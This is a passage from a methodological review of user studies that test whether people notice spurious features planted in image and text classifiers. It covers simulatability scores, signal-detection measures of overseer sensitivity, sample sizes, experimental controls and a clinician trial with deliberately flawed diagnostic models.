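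The researchers tied two other attributes to the label. Around the overlap, Peekies were more often blue and Stretchies more often red, so colour helped the model where the legs did not. The blocks were mostly cubic on clear Peekies and mostly round on clear Stretchies, but shape gave no information in borderline cases. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the label.

The researchers changed one attribute at a time and counted how often the answer changed. They also fitted a straight line to see how well the change in the attribute predicted the change in the model's output score. The measure of fit, *R*², is 1 if the line accounts for all the variation and 0 if it accounts for none.

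| Attribute | Answers that changed | *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 0.933 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.307 |
| Bending of the spine | 3.6% | 0.000 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.006 |

The answer key counted legs, colour and shape as relevant, and background and posture as irrelevant. That is a fair reading of the *R*² column, but participants who called shape irrelevant lost a point even though shape rarely decided the outcome. Anyone who builds such a key should plant features that clearly have either a strong influence or none.

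The main study had 240 participants, all with an academic degree, recruited through an online platform. They watched three tutorial videos and had to pass comprehension tests. Each then saw one of three displays:

- Sorted outputs: 50 pictures in five columns, from "very certain Peeky" to "very certain Stretchy", with no explanation.
- Counterfactuals: rows in which an animal changes step by step until the model's answer flips.
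- Concepts: rows of example pictures that activate the model in a similar way, with the responsible regions highlighted.

Participants marked each of the five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the model and gave a reason. The researchers excluded 48 people whose reasons showed copying or a serious misunderstanding, which left 192. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Attribute (correct answer) | Sorted outputs | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
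|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position (relevant) | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Animal colour (relevant) | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| All five | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

Counterfactuals did not do significantly better overall than the sorted outputs (p = 0.441). They helped people find the colour bias but also led more people to suspect the background (both differences significant, p = 0.033). A single deployment rating would not have shown this trade-off.

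The colour result calls for some caution because the researchers had not planned the comparisons of single attributes in advance, and scores on single attributes vary a good deal between groups. Among people shown sorted outputs, 74.4% of the 43 in a preliminary study were right about block shape, compared with 93.0% in the main study. That 19-point gap is not much smaller than the 23 points by which counterfactuals improved the detection of colour.

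The concept display misled participants. The group that saw it scored lower than someone would have by calling every attribute relevant (60%) or every attribute irrelevant (40%). They scored 18.6% on the background, which was irrelevant, so 81% of them thought the model used it. Only 46% thought it used the legs. The true result may be worse, because the researchers excluded 21 of the 80 people in this group for poor answers, compared with 9 of the 80 who saw sorted outputs.

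### Why people got the features wrong

The written reasons explain some of the errors. Many participants expected a relevant feature to hold in every picture. One rejected colour because "there are blue stretchy and also blue peeky animals". Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. Those who accepted that a Peeky was only more likely to be blue coped better with the exceptions.

This error also matters outside the experiment. A model that estimates age from both the hand bones and a hospital tag in an X-ray will sometimes be right despite the tag. An overseer who takes one such correct estimate as proof that the tag is harmless will approve the model.

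People who saw concepts had a related problem, because they expected the display to highlight all of a relevant feature and nothing else. One participant would have accepted the legs as relevant only if the highlighting had covered just the legs and the end of the spine, but it covered at least the whole animal in every picture. Colour, shape and posture also occupy the same pixels, so participants could not tell from a highlighted animal which of them mattered. The highlighting came from a coarse eight-by-eight grid and may have spilled over the animal's edges, which would help explain why so many people blamed the background.

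Participants' errors with counterfactuals came partly from the images themselves. Sixt and colleagues trained a second network to measure what changed along each row of images. On a scale from 0 to 1, leg position changed by 0.662 on average, shape by 0.624, colour by 0.440 and background by 0.045. The change in background was tiny but visible. Of the 21 participants who mentioned it, 12 concluded that the model used the background and 9 thought the change was too slight to matter. Researchers can measure such side effects before recruiting participants.

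Asking participants to rate features is cheap to run and mark. Sixt and colleagues estimate that comparing one new display with sorted outputs would cost about £1,400. But the list of features to rate includes the planted ones, and the tutorial had told everyone to look for biases. The 59.2% who found the colour bias in the sorted outputs had been asked directly about colour. An open question such as "How does the model tell these animals apart?" doesn't name the features, but it requires finding people to mark the answers.

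### Predicting what the model will answer

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do. Researchers call this simulatability. *ConSim* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which participants read about the task, study examples with the model's outputs and perhaps explanations, and then predict its outputs on new examples.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* applied this to the wolf and husky task, with a new classifier that relied on the background. In each of three sessions, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers on seven new ones. They saw heat maps only while studying, because a heat map shown with a test picture might give away the answer without teaching them how the classifier works.

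The researchers chose the pictures so that the classifier was right about half of them. A participant who simply named the animal would therefore match it 50% of the time. To compare displays, they defined a score called Utility:

$$\text{Utility-}K=\frac{P\bigl(\psi^{(K)}(x)=f(x)\bigr)}{P\bigl(\psi^{(0)}(x)=f(x)\bigr)}$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the classifier's answer to picture *x*. ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(*x*) is the prediction of a person who has studied *K* pictures with explanations, and ψ⁽⁰⁾(*x*) is the prediction of a person who has studied the same pictures without them. A ratio of 1 means the explanations made no difference. The overall Utility summarises the curve across the sessions, and for these results it equals the average of the three ratios. For the heat-map method Grad-CAM, that is (77.6/55.7 + 85.7/66.2 + 84.1/62.9)/3 = 1.34.

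| Display | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% | 1 |
| Uninformative map | 53.3% | 61.0% | 61.4% | 0.95 |
| Plain gradient | 53.9% | 69.6% | 73.3% | 1.06 |
| Integrated Gradients | 67.4% | 72.8% | 73.2% | 1.15 |
| SmoothGrad | 68.7% | 75.3% | 78.0% | 1.20 |
| Occlusion | 71.0% | 75.7% | 78.1% | 1.22 |
| Grad-CAM | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% | 1.34 |

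Grad-CAM marks broad regions, and occlusion covers one patch at a time to see how the output changes. Participants who saw either of these or SmoothGrad did significantly better than those who saw no explanation. Each of the 242 participants saw only one display, so practice cannot explain the difference, though it might in the original test.

We can roughly estimate how many participants learned the background rule by assuming that each one either knew it and always predicted correctly, or went by the animal and was right half the time. Then the Grad-CAM group's 84.1% accuracy would mean that 68% of them knew the rule by the third session, and the 62.9% accuracy of the group without explanations would mean that 26% did. Some people probably partly knew the rule, but the estimate suggests that a fair number did not learn it even with the best heat map.

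The uninformative map marked whatever would catch the eye in a picture, without using the classifier. It tests whether any coloured overlay makes people more attentive. It did not help, so the gains from Grad-CAM came from its content. The researchers also suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none. That claim is weaker, because the difference is small and, in a second task with two families of leaves, the uninformative map scored slightly above 1 (1.02).

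Utility also has a ceiling that depends on how well people do without help. In the leaf task they averaged 75%, so perfect predictions would have scored only about 1.33. The best heat maps there scored 1.13, compared with 1.34 for Grad-CAM in the wolf task. The gap is much smaller when measured as a share of the possible improvement, with the plain gradient achieving 39% for leaves and Grad-CAM 54% for wolves. Researchers who report Utility should print the raw percentages next to it.

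### When heat maps do not help with prediction

In their third task, the researchers showed participants how a standard network trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, classified images of kit foxes and red foxes, which it often confuses. No heat map helped, as utility ranged from 0.90 to 1.00 and the differences between the groups were not significant.

The researchers think this is because a heat map shows which part of an image a model uses, but not which feature of that part. This hardly matters for a patch of snow, but with a fox's ear, the model could be using its width, point or colour. In support of this explanation, they found that the more alike the highlighted regions of the two categories looked, the less the heat maps helped. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a thesis by one of the researchers, concludes that heat maps are enough to identify biases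 in simple settings but are ineffective in complex ones.

One weakness of the comparison is that the wolf classifier followed a simple rule, while the fox classifier may not have. If the fox classifier's mistakes follow no rule that a person could state, no display would have let participants predict them. Researchers could separate the two explanations by planting a flaw that needs the "what", such as reliance on the shape of a fox's ear, because they would then know that a rule exists.

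Predicting a model's answers also differs from overseeing it. A participant can learn that snow means "wolf", predict perfectly, and never consider whether snow is a bad way to recognise wolves. Half of the wolf classifier's displayed answers were also wrong, so it looked far worse than the knee model would.

### Predictions that need no knowledge of the model

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found a problem that may also affect human participants. They asked language models, in place of people, to predict the outputs of text classifiers. They balanced right and wrong outputs so that always giving the true category would score 0.5. But on several collections of texts, the language models scored above 0.7 with only the task description and the category names.

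A predictor with no information about the classifier can still score 0.7 by making some of the same mistakes. Matching the classifier on every text it gets right earns only 0.5, because those are half of the texts. The other 0.2 requires matching at least 40% of its errors. A person could also misread an ambiguous review the same way the classifier does. Balancing right and wrong answers therefore doesn't guarantee a baseline of 50%, so a measured baseline like the one in Utility is safer.

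Adding explanations changed the language models' predictions only a little. When the researchers replaced the category names with labels such as "Class 0", the best-scoring "explanation" merely revealed which category each label stood for. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a giveaway as a comparison, and showing more of the classifier's errors, since errors separate knowledge of the classifier from knowledge of the subject. Language models are cheap enough for piloting a prediction task, but a good score from them is weak evidence that people would use the explanation.

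*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of explanations for a bird classifier, handles the same difficulty by scoring each response against both the model's answer and the true species. A participant who names the right bird when the model is wrong knows about birds but has failed to predict the model's answer.

Researchers can also ask participants to predict a model's output for a changed input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, where people predict the output for an input, from counterfactual simulation, where they see an input with its output and explanation, then predict the output when the input changes. Counterfactual simulation suits planted flaws well. A participant could see a tagged X-ray that the model assigns to the pre-puberty group, then predict its answer for the same X-ray without the tag. The spurious score already measures how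 often the tag determines the answer.

### Choosing the better of two models

In the paper that introduced the wolf and husky test, Ribeiro and colleagues also asked people to choose between two text classifiers. Both sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism". One had picked up accidental features of the collection. For example, the word "Posting", from the message headers, appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. For the other, the researchers had removed many such features by hand. They then tested both on web pages about the same two subjects.

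| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out newsgroup posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The worse classifier had higher test accuracy than the cleaned one. The participants were crowd workers who knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. They saw explanations from both classifiers side by side, for six posts with up to six highlighted words each, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. The researchers tested four combinations of explanation method and way of choosing posts, with 100 people for each. Participants were good at identifying the cleaned classifier with all four combinations. They did best with LIME explanations of posts that a program had picked to cover many important words without repetition.

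One advantage of a forced choice is that general suspicion doesn't help participants, because they can't reject both models. But the comparison makes the flaw easier to see, because header words such as "Posting" look odd next to another classifier's religious vocabulary and might go unnoticed on their own. A correct choice also doesn't mean the chosen model is fit for use, since the cleaned classifier still got 31% of the new pages wrong.

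### Marking features for removal

Ribeiro and colleagues then gave crowd workers the worse classifier to repair. Ten people each saw ten posts, with ten words highlighted in each post, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The researchers retrained the classifier once for each person, without the words that person had marked. Five new people worked on each of the ten resulting classifiers, and five more worked on each of the 50 that those produced, which resulted in 250 classifiers.

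Accuracy on the web pages, which the workers never saw, rose with each round. Each round took a person 3.6 minutes on average. With the program that picked varied posts, each sequence of three people removed about 200 words. At least half of the workers selected 174 of these, and all selected 68. People without training in machine learning evidently agree on which words have nothing to do with religion.

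Asking participants to delete unsuitable words is more useful than asking for a rating, because the deletions improve the model. But it is a weak test of whether people notice irrelevant features. The instruction tells participants that some words are unsuitable, and the candidates are already marked in the explanation, so participants only have to judge whether a word like "Posting" belongs to the subject.

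In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) ran a similar test on image models. A concept bottleneck model first scores a picture for a set of concepts and then computes its answer from those scores alone, so deleting a concept removes it from the calculation. Of their two models, PIP-Net shows its concepts as patches cut from training pictures, and Post-hoc CBM uses words such as "hooked seabird beak" or "harbor".

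Six graduate students in computer science marked the spurious concepts in both models for two image datasets. Waterbirds contains land birds and water birds, mostly in front of a matching background. MetaShift contains cats and dogs, with indoor or outdoor scenes as the spurious feature. The instructions explained the problem using the example of a classifier that recognises wolves by snow, so the students knew what kind of flaw to look for.

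The table gives worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the combination of animal and background where it performs worst. Relying on the background lowers this accuracy because the model misclassifies a water bird in a forest.

| Model and pictures | Original | Marked concepts removed | Removed and retrained with CBDebug | Agreement between students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 79.4% | 97.9% |
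| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4% | 55.0% | 57.3% | 82.4% |
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 51.9% | 51.4% |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5% | 73.9% | 89.3% | 44.8% |

Removing the concepts improved PIP-Net slightly but made Post-hoc CBM worse. Enouen and Galhotra suggest this is because Post-hoc CBM used only 10 to 30 concepts, while PIP-Net used 100 to 200. Post-hoc CBM had relied so heavily on the background that little else remained after the removal. Ordinary retraining introduced new background concepts. After the students removed "beach", "harbor" and "lake", the retrained model began using "water".

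Their own method, CBDebug, uses the students' marks to change the training data. It gives more weight to pictures that break the usual link between a marked concept and the label, such as a water bird in front of trees. It also mixes images of the marked concepts into other pictures, so that the concepts stop predicting the label. This raised worst-group accuracy in all four cases, although the results for Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds varied widely between sessions (standard deviation 16 points).

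Removing the concepts that the students marked made Post-hoc CBM worse, but using the same marks with CBDebug appears to have doubled its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The final accuracy depends at least as much on the repair method as on the people. To isolate the students' contribution, researchers can run the same repair with concepts marked at random.

The agreement figures are also easy to misread. If they count every concept on which two students gave the same answer, they will be high whenever both students leave most concepts unmarked. Two people who each mark 5% of the concepts at random would agree on about 90% of them. The low figures for Post-hoc CBM are more informative. Students disagreed about half the time on concepts described in words, even though they knew what kind of flaw to look for.

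Enouen and Galhotra also had a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, mark the word-based concepts. After repair with CBDebug, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 58.3% with the language model's marks and 51.9% with the students' marks. The language model was given only the names of the concepts and a description of the task. A person can tell from general knowledge that a beach is not part of a bird, so a good result on this task is weak evidence that they can oversee a model.

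In these studies, participants also had to wait for retraining before anyone knew whether their changes had worked. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, avoid this delay by calculating in advance a set of models that fit the training data about equally well. The models all compare pictures with the same stored example patches, called prototypes, but weight them differently. When a user rejects a prototype, the program switches within seconds to a model that doesn't use it, or reports that no accurate model can do without it. The researchers had users reject prototypes to correct a bird classifier with a planted bias. They assume that users can easily identify flaws in such models, which a test of noticing has to establish.

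### Sorting features that nobody planted

Marking features can also reveal flaws in ordinary models. For *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) took 232 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and, for each, the five internal features that contributed most to a network's answer. Crowd workers saw the five pictures that activated a feature most strongly, heat maps of those pictures, and versions altered to exaggerate the feature. They also saw a definition of the category and three typical pictures. The workers then said whether the feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background.

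Five workers judged each of the 1,160 features, and the majority decided. They classed 160 features, from 93 of the 232 categories, as spurious. For the categories "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious.

To extend these judgements to more pictures, the researchers collected 65 per feature and asked other workers whether the five with the strongest activation and the five with the weakest highlighted the same thing. For 152 of the 160 spurious features (95%), most workers said they did, so the labels based on five pictures also held for the larger set.

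The workers' answers could not show whether any other model used these features, so Singla and Feizi tested that separately by adding noise to the highlighted regions. A widely used network recognised drakes with 95.4% accuracy. Noise on any of the spurious features, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 points, while noise on parts of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6. An overseer who has only a heat map must judge both whether a feature belongs to a drake, which crowd workers can answer, and whether the model depends on it, which researchers can test by experiment.

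The workers' question also defined a spurious feature as anything that is not part of the object. By that definition, water is a spurious feature for ducks, though some people would call it reasonable evidence of one. Singla and Feizi warn that the method may miss features with no location in the image, such as a person's gender, because workers could judge only what the pictures highlighted.

### Which examples to show and what to ask first

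All of these tasks depend on which examples participants see. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, criticise tests that show only examples in which the flaw is visible. They planted a flaw in a classifier of film reviews by deleting every negative training sentence that contained the word "movie". Accuracy fell to 47.5% on test sentences with that word, but fewer than 3.3% of the test sentences contained it. A participant who saw ten random test sentences would therefore have a more than 70% chance of seeing none with the word (0.967¹⁰ ≈ 0.71).

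Showing participants ten sentences that contain "movie" tests whether they recognise the flaw when they see it, while letting them choose their own examples also tests whether they can find it. Idahl and colleagues would like tests to record how quickly users detect a flaw, which researchers could easily report as the number of examples users needed.

Researchers can combine several tasks in one session if they start with the questions that reveal least about the flaw. With the knee model, they could ask the engineer whether she would deploy it and why, and then how she thinks it reaches its answers. Next, she could predict its answers for X-rays in which the tag and the bones point to different diagnoses. A list of features that includes the tag should come last. If she approves the model but describes the tag in her own words before seeing the list, she noticed the flaw and tolerated it.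 If she mentions the tag only after reading it on the list, the display contained the evidence but she needed the hint.

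## Scoring detection against a sound model

An engineer who rejects the flawed knee model may have noticed the tag, or she may reject any model with a strange-looking heat map. The hit rate is the same in both cases, and the wolf and husky test could not distinguish between these explanations because it did not include a sound model.

Suppose researchers compare two displays. With each display, some overseers judge flawed models and others judge sound ones.

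| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed models rejected (hit rate) | 70% | 90% |
| Sound models rejected (false alarm rate) | 40% | 80% |
| Correct decisions, with equal numbers of each | 65% | 55% |

Overseers using display B catch more flawed models than those using display A, but they also reject most of the sound ones. A manager could get the same hit and false alarm rates from display A by randomly rejecting two-thirds of the models its overseers approved. The hit rate would rise to 0.70 + 0.30 × ⅔ = 0.90 and the false alarm rate to 0.40 + 0.60 × ⅔ = 0.80.

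Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, make the same point about tests in which people look for errors in an AI's draft: "A test that scores only hits rewards suspicion." They include true but surprising statements alongside the errors. The equivalent here is to add the tag to the sound model's pictures too, so that its heat maps may highlight a tag the model doesn't use.

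### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give one of the two answers. Psychologists developed it to study tasks such as hearing a faint tone. Applied to oversight, it assumes that the overseer sees evidence of a flaw in every model, and that the amount varies from case to case but is higher on average for flawed models. The overseer rejects a model when the evidence exceeds her threshold. In the simplest version, the evidence follows one bell curve for flawed models and another of equal width for sound models.

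If *H* is the hit rate and *F* the false alarm rate, the sensitivity *d*′ and the threshold *c* are

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[z(H)+z(F)\bigr]$$

The function *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.9) = 1.28. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and it is zero if people reject flawed and sound models equally often. The threshold *c* is zero midway between the curves. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which uses these formulas to study when language models act, calls a positive *c* conservative. An overseer with a positive *c* needs strong evidence before she rejects a model.

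- Display A: *d*′ = 0.524 − (−0.253) = 0.78, and *c* = −0.14
- Display B: *d*′ = 1.282 − 0.842 = 0.44, and *c* = −1.06

Display B's overseers are worse than display A's at telling flawed models from sound ones, and they reject models on much weaker evidence. They catch 90% of the flawed models but also reject 80% of the sound ones. If display A's overseers lowered their threshold for rejection until they caught 90% of the flawed models too, they would reject 69% of the sound ones.

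Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose this theory for human oversight in general. They argue that oversight can work only if people reliably detect errors, and that different factors may affect people's sensitivity to errors and their readiness to report them. They extend the theory to unfair outputs, for which someone must first choose a standard of fairness. Researchers who plant a flaw avoid part of this difficulty because they have measured which models use the feature.

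*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that accuracy alone can hide a change in decision threshold. If overseers with a third display rejected 50% of flawed models and 20% of sound ones, 65% of their decisions would be correct, as with display A, but they would accept 50% of the flawed models instead of 30%.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, including medical diagnoses and judgements of fake videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong and 66% of the time when it was right. The first figure alone would overstate how well they detected errors. Treating these averages as a hit rate and a false alarm rate gives a *d*′ of only about 0.43.

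Berger and colleagues compared this with a procedure in which a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, settles each disagreement. The second person went against the AI in only 47% of the disagreements where the AI was wrong and only 29% of those where it was right. This second procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, because the AI was right in most disagreements. Choosing by hit rate alone would have favoured the less accurate procedure. However, participants judged single outputs and did not have to decide whether to reject a whole model.

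### If people either notice the flaw or guess

The bell curves may be the wrong picture for a planted tag, which a person may simply see or miss. Suppose a share *q* of overseers notice the flaw and reject the model, and the rest reject it as often as they would a sound one. Then *H* = *q* + (1 − *q*)*F*, so

$$q=\frac{H-F}{1-F}$$

This gives 0.30/0.60 = 0.5 for display A and 0.10/0.20 = 0.5 for display B. On this assumption, half of the overseers notice the flaw with either display, and display B only makes the others more suspicious.

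Display B therefore scores worse than the other display under signal detection theory and the same under the simpler theory, despite its higher hit rate. Researchers can learn which theory fits by asking participants for their reasons. If about half of each group name the tag, the simpler theory is probably close to the truth.

A rating scale gives more information than a yes-or-no answer. With ratings from 1 to 5, researchers can first count only a 1 as a rejection, then a 1 or 2, and so on, and get a hit rate and a false alarm rate at each cutoff. Plotting these pairs produces a curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen flawed model gets a lower rating than a randomly chosen sound one, counting ties as half.

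### What a miss and a false alarm cost

Display B may still seem preferable if missing a flaw is very expensive. If *p* is the share of flawed models, and a miss costs *C*_M and a false alarm *C*_FA, the average cost per model is

$$p\,(1-H)\,C_M+(1-p)\,F\,C_{FA}$$

The table applies this to 50 flawed and 50 sound models, with the cost of a false alarm set to 1.

| Decision rule | Misses | False alarms | Total if a miss costs 1 | If it costs 2 | If it costs 10 |
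|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display A | 15 | 20 | 35 | 50 | 170 |
| Display B | 5 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 90 |
| Reject every model | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Approve every model | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 500 |

Display B is better than display A once a miss is more than twice as bad as a false alarm. But rejecting every model is then better still, so display B is never the best choice. This also holds when flawed models are rarer, although a miss must then be even worse relative to a false alarm for display B to be better than display A.

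A hospital can't reject every model if it wants to use one. But if a rejection only leads to another check, such as adding the tag to some X-rays, a false alarm only adds the work of that check. If that work is small compared with the harm from a missed flaw, the hospital should run the check on every model and not rely on people looking at heat maps to decide which models need it.

Costs also determine the best threshold for a given display. In the formula that Peh and colleagues give, adapted here to models, an overseer should reject a model when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a flawed model as from a sound one:

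$$\beta^{*}=\frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{flawed})}\cdot\frac{V_{CR}+C_{FA}}{V_{H}+C_{M}}$$

*V*_CR is the value of correctly approving a sound model, and *V*_H is the value of catching a flawed one. Both are zero in the example because it counts only costs. If half the models are flawed and a miss costs 2, β* is ½. Display A's overseers would then reject 90% of the flawed models and 69% of the sound ones, and the total cost would fall from 50 to about 45 without a better display.

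*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* notes that people move their thresholds when the payoffs change. Researchers should therefore give every group the same explanation of what happens after an approval or a rejection. Otherwise participants have to guess the consequences, and their guesses will add variation to the results.

### How many participants a test needs

Suppose 50% of participants detect a flaw without an explanation, and researchers want to know whether an explanation raises this to 70%. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that does not exist, and want an 80% chance (the power) of finding one that does. If each person gives one yes-or-no answer, the number needed in each group is

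$$n=\frac{\Bigl(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Bigr)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here *p*₁ = 0.5, *p*₂ = 0.7, and their average *p̄* = 0.6. The normal-curve values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. The formula gives (1.358 + 0.571)²/0.04, or about 93 people per group.

Many published studies used smaller groups. The last column shows how high detection would have to rise from 50% for a group of that size to have 80% power.

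| Study | People per group | Detectable rise from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues, wolves and huskies | 27, one group asked twice | Not comparable |
| Ribeiro and colleagues, choice of text classifier | 100 | To 69% |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2022 | 25 on average | To 86% |
| Sixt and colleagues, main study | 59 to 71 after exclusions | To 74% |
| *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, wolf task | About 30 | To 83% |

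The last column is a rough guide, because most of these studies collected more than one yes-or-no answer per person. In the wolf prediction task, each participant made 21 scored predictions, so 30 people gave a fairly precise average. When each person makes a single decision about deployment, 25 people per group are too few, because a real rise from 50% to 70% would reach significance only about 30% of the time. A non-significant result from groups this small is weak evidence that the explanation does not help.

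Comparing sensitivity takes many more people than comparing hit rates, because sensitivity depends on both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and both are uncertain. A rate *r* based on *n* people gives *z*(*r*) a variance of roughly *r*(1 − *r*)/(*n*φ²), where φ is the height of the normal curve at *z*(*r*). With 93 judgements of flawed models and 93 of sound ones for each display, the 95% confidence interval for *d*′ would be about 0.41 to 1.15 for display A and −0.01 to 0.89 for display B. Distinguishing the two displays with 80% power would take about 570 judgements in each of the four groups, or nearly 2,300 people if each judged one model.

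Few teams have the resources for that. A reasonable compromise is to give everyone several models in random order, analyse the first judgements separately, and use a statistical model that allows for differences between people, since answers from one person are not independent. Someone who rejects all five flawed models has a hit rate of 1, for which *z* is infinite. The usual correction, which Peh and colleagues also use, adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of flawed models, giving 5.5/6 = 0.92.

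### Controls

| Control | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| A group that sees no explanation | Crediting the explanation with what people notice in the outputs |
| A group that sees an uninformative explanation | Crediting the explanation's content with the effect of having any display |
| Random assignment | Mistaking a difference between people for a difference between displays |
| Several flawed and several sound models | Mistaking a peculiarity of one model for a general result |
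| Preregistration | Choosing the measure that gives the most striking result |
| A written coding rule for free-text answers | Changing what counts as noticing from one answer to the next |

Different people should be tested with and without explanations. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* criticises an earlier study in which participants always saw the same examples first without explanations and then with them, because practice could explain any improvement. The group without explanations also needs as much to look at as the others, so Sixt and colleagues showed the same number of pictures in every display.

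Even an uninformative explanation can have effects. In a reanalysis of a study on spotting deceptive texts, *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) finds that heat maps highlighting words at random improved people's decisions, as LIME heat maps and similar examples did. Without the random maps for comparison, LIME's benefit would have seemed to come entirely from its content. In the wolf prediction task, however, an uninformative map did not help. Findings on trust are similarly mixed. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes some studies in which incorrect explanations raised trust and others in which nonsensical ones lowered it.

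The uninformative map in the wolf task highlighted whatever would catch the eye. With a planted tag, such a map might highlight the tag and reveal the flaw by accident. A random map avoids this, though it may look so odd that people distrust it. Using both uninformative maps would show whether participants respond to the content of a real heat map or just to a highlighted tag.

Random assignment loses some of its value if researchers later exclude more people from one group than from another. Sixt and colleagues replaced 145 respondents during their main study, for reasons such as failing a comprehension test twice, and part of the tutorial differed between displays. If a harder display causes more of the weaker participants in its group to be excluded, it can look better than it is. Researchers should report exclusions for each group and repeat the analysis with everyone who gave an answer.

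Adding participants doesn't make up for testing only one flawed model. Suppose hit rates vary between flawed models with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A result from one model could then be about 20 points away from the average for such models, however many people judge it. With five models, the average result could still be about 9 points away. The main study by Sixt and colleagues had 240 participants but only one model, and they acknowledge that a different set of biases might have given different results.

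Preregistration means publishing the main measure, analysis, number of participants and exclusion rules before collecting data. For a deployment rating, the plan must also state which ratings count as a rejection. In the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, blinded participants with heat maps gave the flawed model a median rating of 3 out of 5. At least half of them rejected the model if a 3 counts as a rejection, but at most half did if only 1 and 2 count. Someone who chose the cut-off after seeing the data could report either result.

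A public plan also lets readers see how the analysis changed. Sixt and colleagues planned one-sided tests for their preliminary study but reported two-sided ones, which are stricter. They also corrected the p-values of their unplanned comparisons for the number of tests.

Free-text answers need a scoring rule written in advance, with examples. If the planted feature is a hospital tag, the rule must specify whether "something in the corner" counts as detection. Two people should code every answer independently, without knowing which model or display the participant saw. They can report their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The two annotators in the study by Sixt and colleagues reached 0.55 and 0.64 when deciding whose answers showed a serious misunderstanding, and settled their disagreements by discussion. Peh and colleagues recommend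 adding a ruling to the written rules whenever a new kind of answer comes up, so that later answers like it get the same mark.

The coders should apply the same rule to people who judged the sound model. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* coded free-text answers for whether participants noticed that a model was discriminatory. In a test with a planted tag, some participants will say that the sound model relies on it too, perhaps because a heat map highlighted it. If 60% of the people who judged the flawed model name the tag, and 45% of those who judged the sound model do, most of that 60% may have named it only because it was easy to see.

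## Flawed models that advise on patients and exam candidates

The knee engineer decides once whether a hospital should use a model, while a doctor who works with one sees its estimate each time she makes a decision about a patient. If she doesn't notice a flaw, researchers can measure the harm by counting wrong diagnoses. They can also compare her decisions with those she makes without the model to see whether she would have done better alone.

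### A trial with 457 clinicians

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a randomised trial of this kind in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician worked online through up to nine vignettes, which are short case descriptions, of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette included the patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For every patient, the clinician judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were causes.

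The first two vignettes measured baseline accuracy without AI. Six included a model's estimates for the three diseases, with a standard model used in half of these vignettes and a flawed one in the other half. In the remaining vignette, according to the trade publication The Hospitalist, a hypothetical colleague gave advice. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the estimates and 231 to see the estimates alone.

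Each clinician encountered one of three deliberately introduced model flaws. The trial's public record, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes these flaws.

| Disease | When the flawed model always gave a high likelihood |
|---|---|
| Pneumonia | The patient was 80 or older |
| Heart failure | The patient's body mass index was 30 or more |
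| COPD | The X-ray had gone through a particular image filter |

For the other two diseases, the clinician still saw the standard model's estimates.

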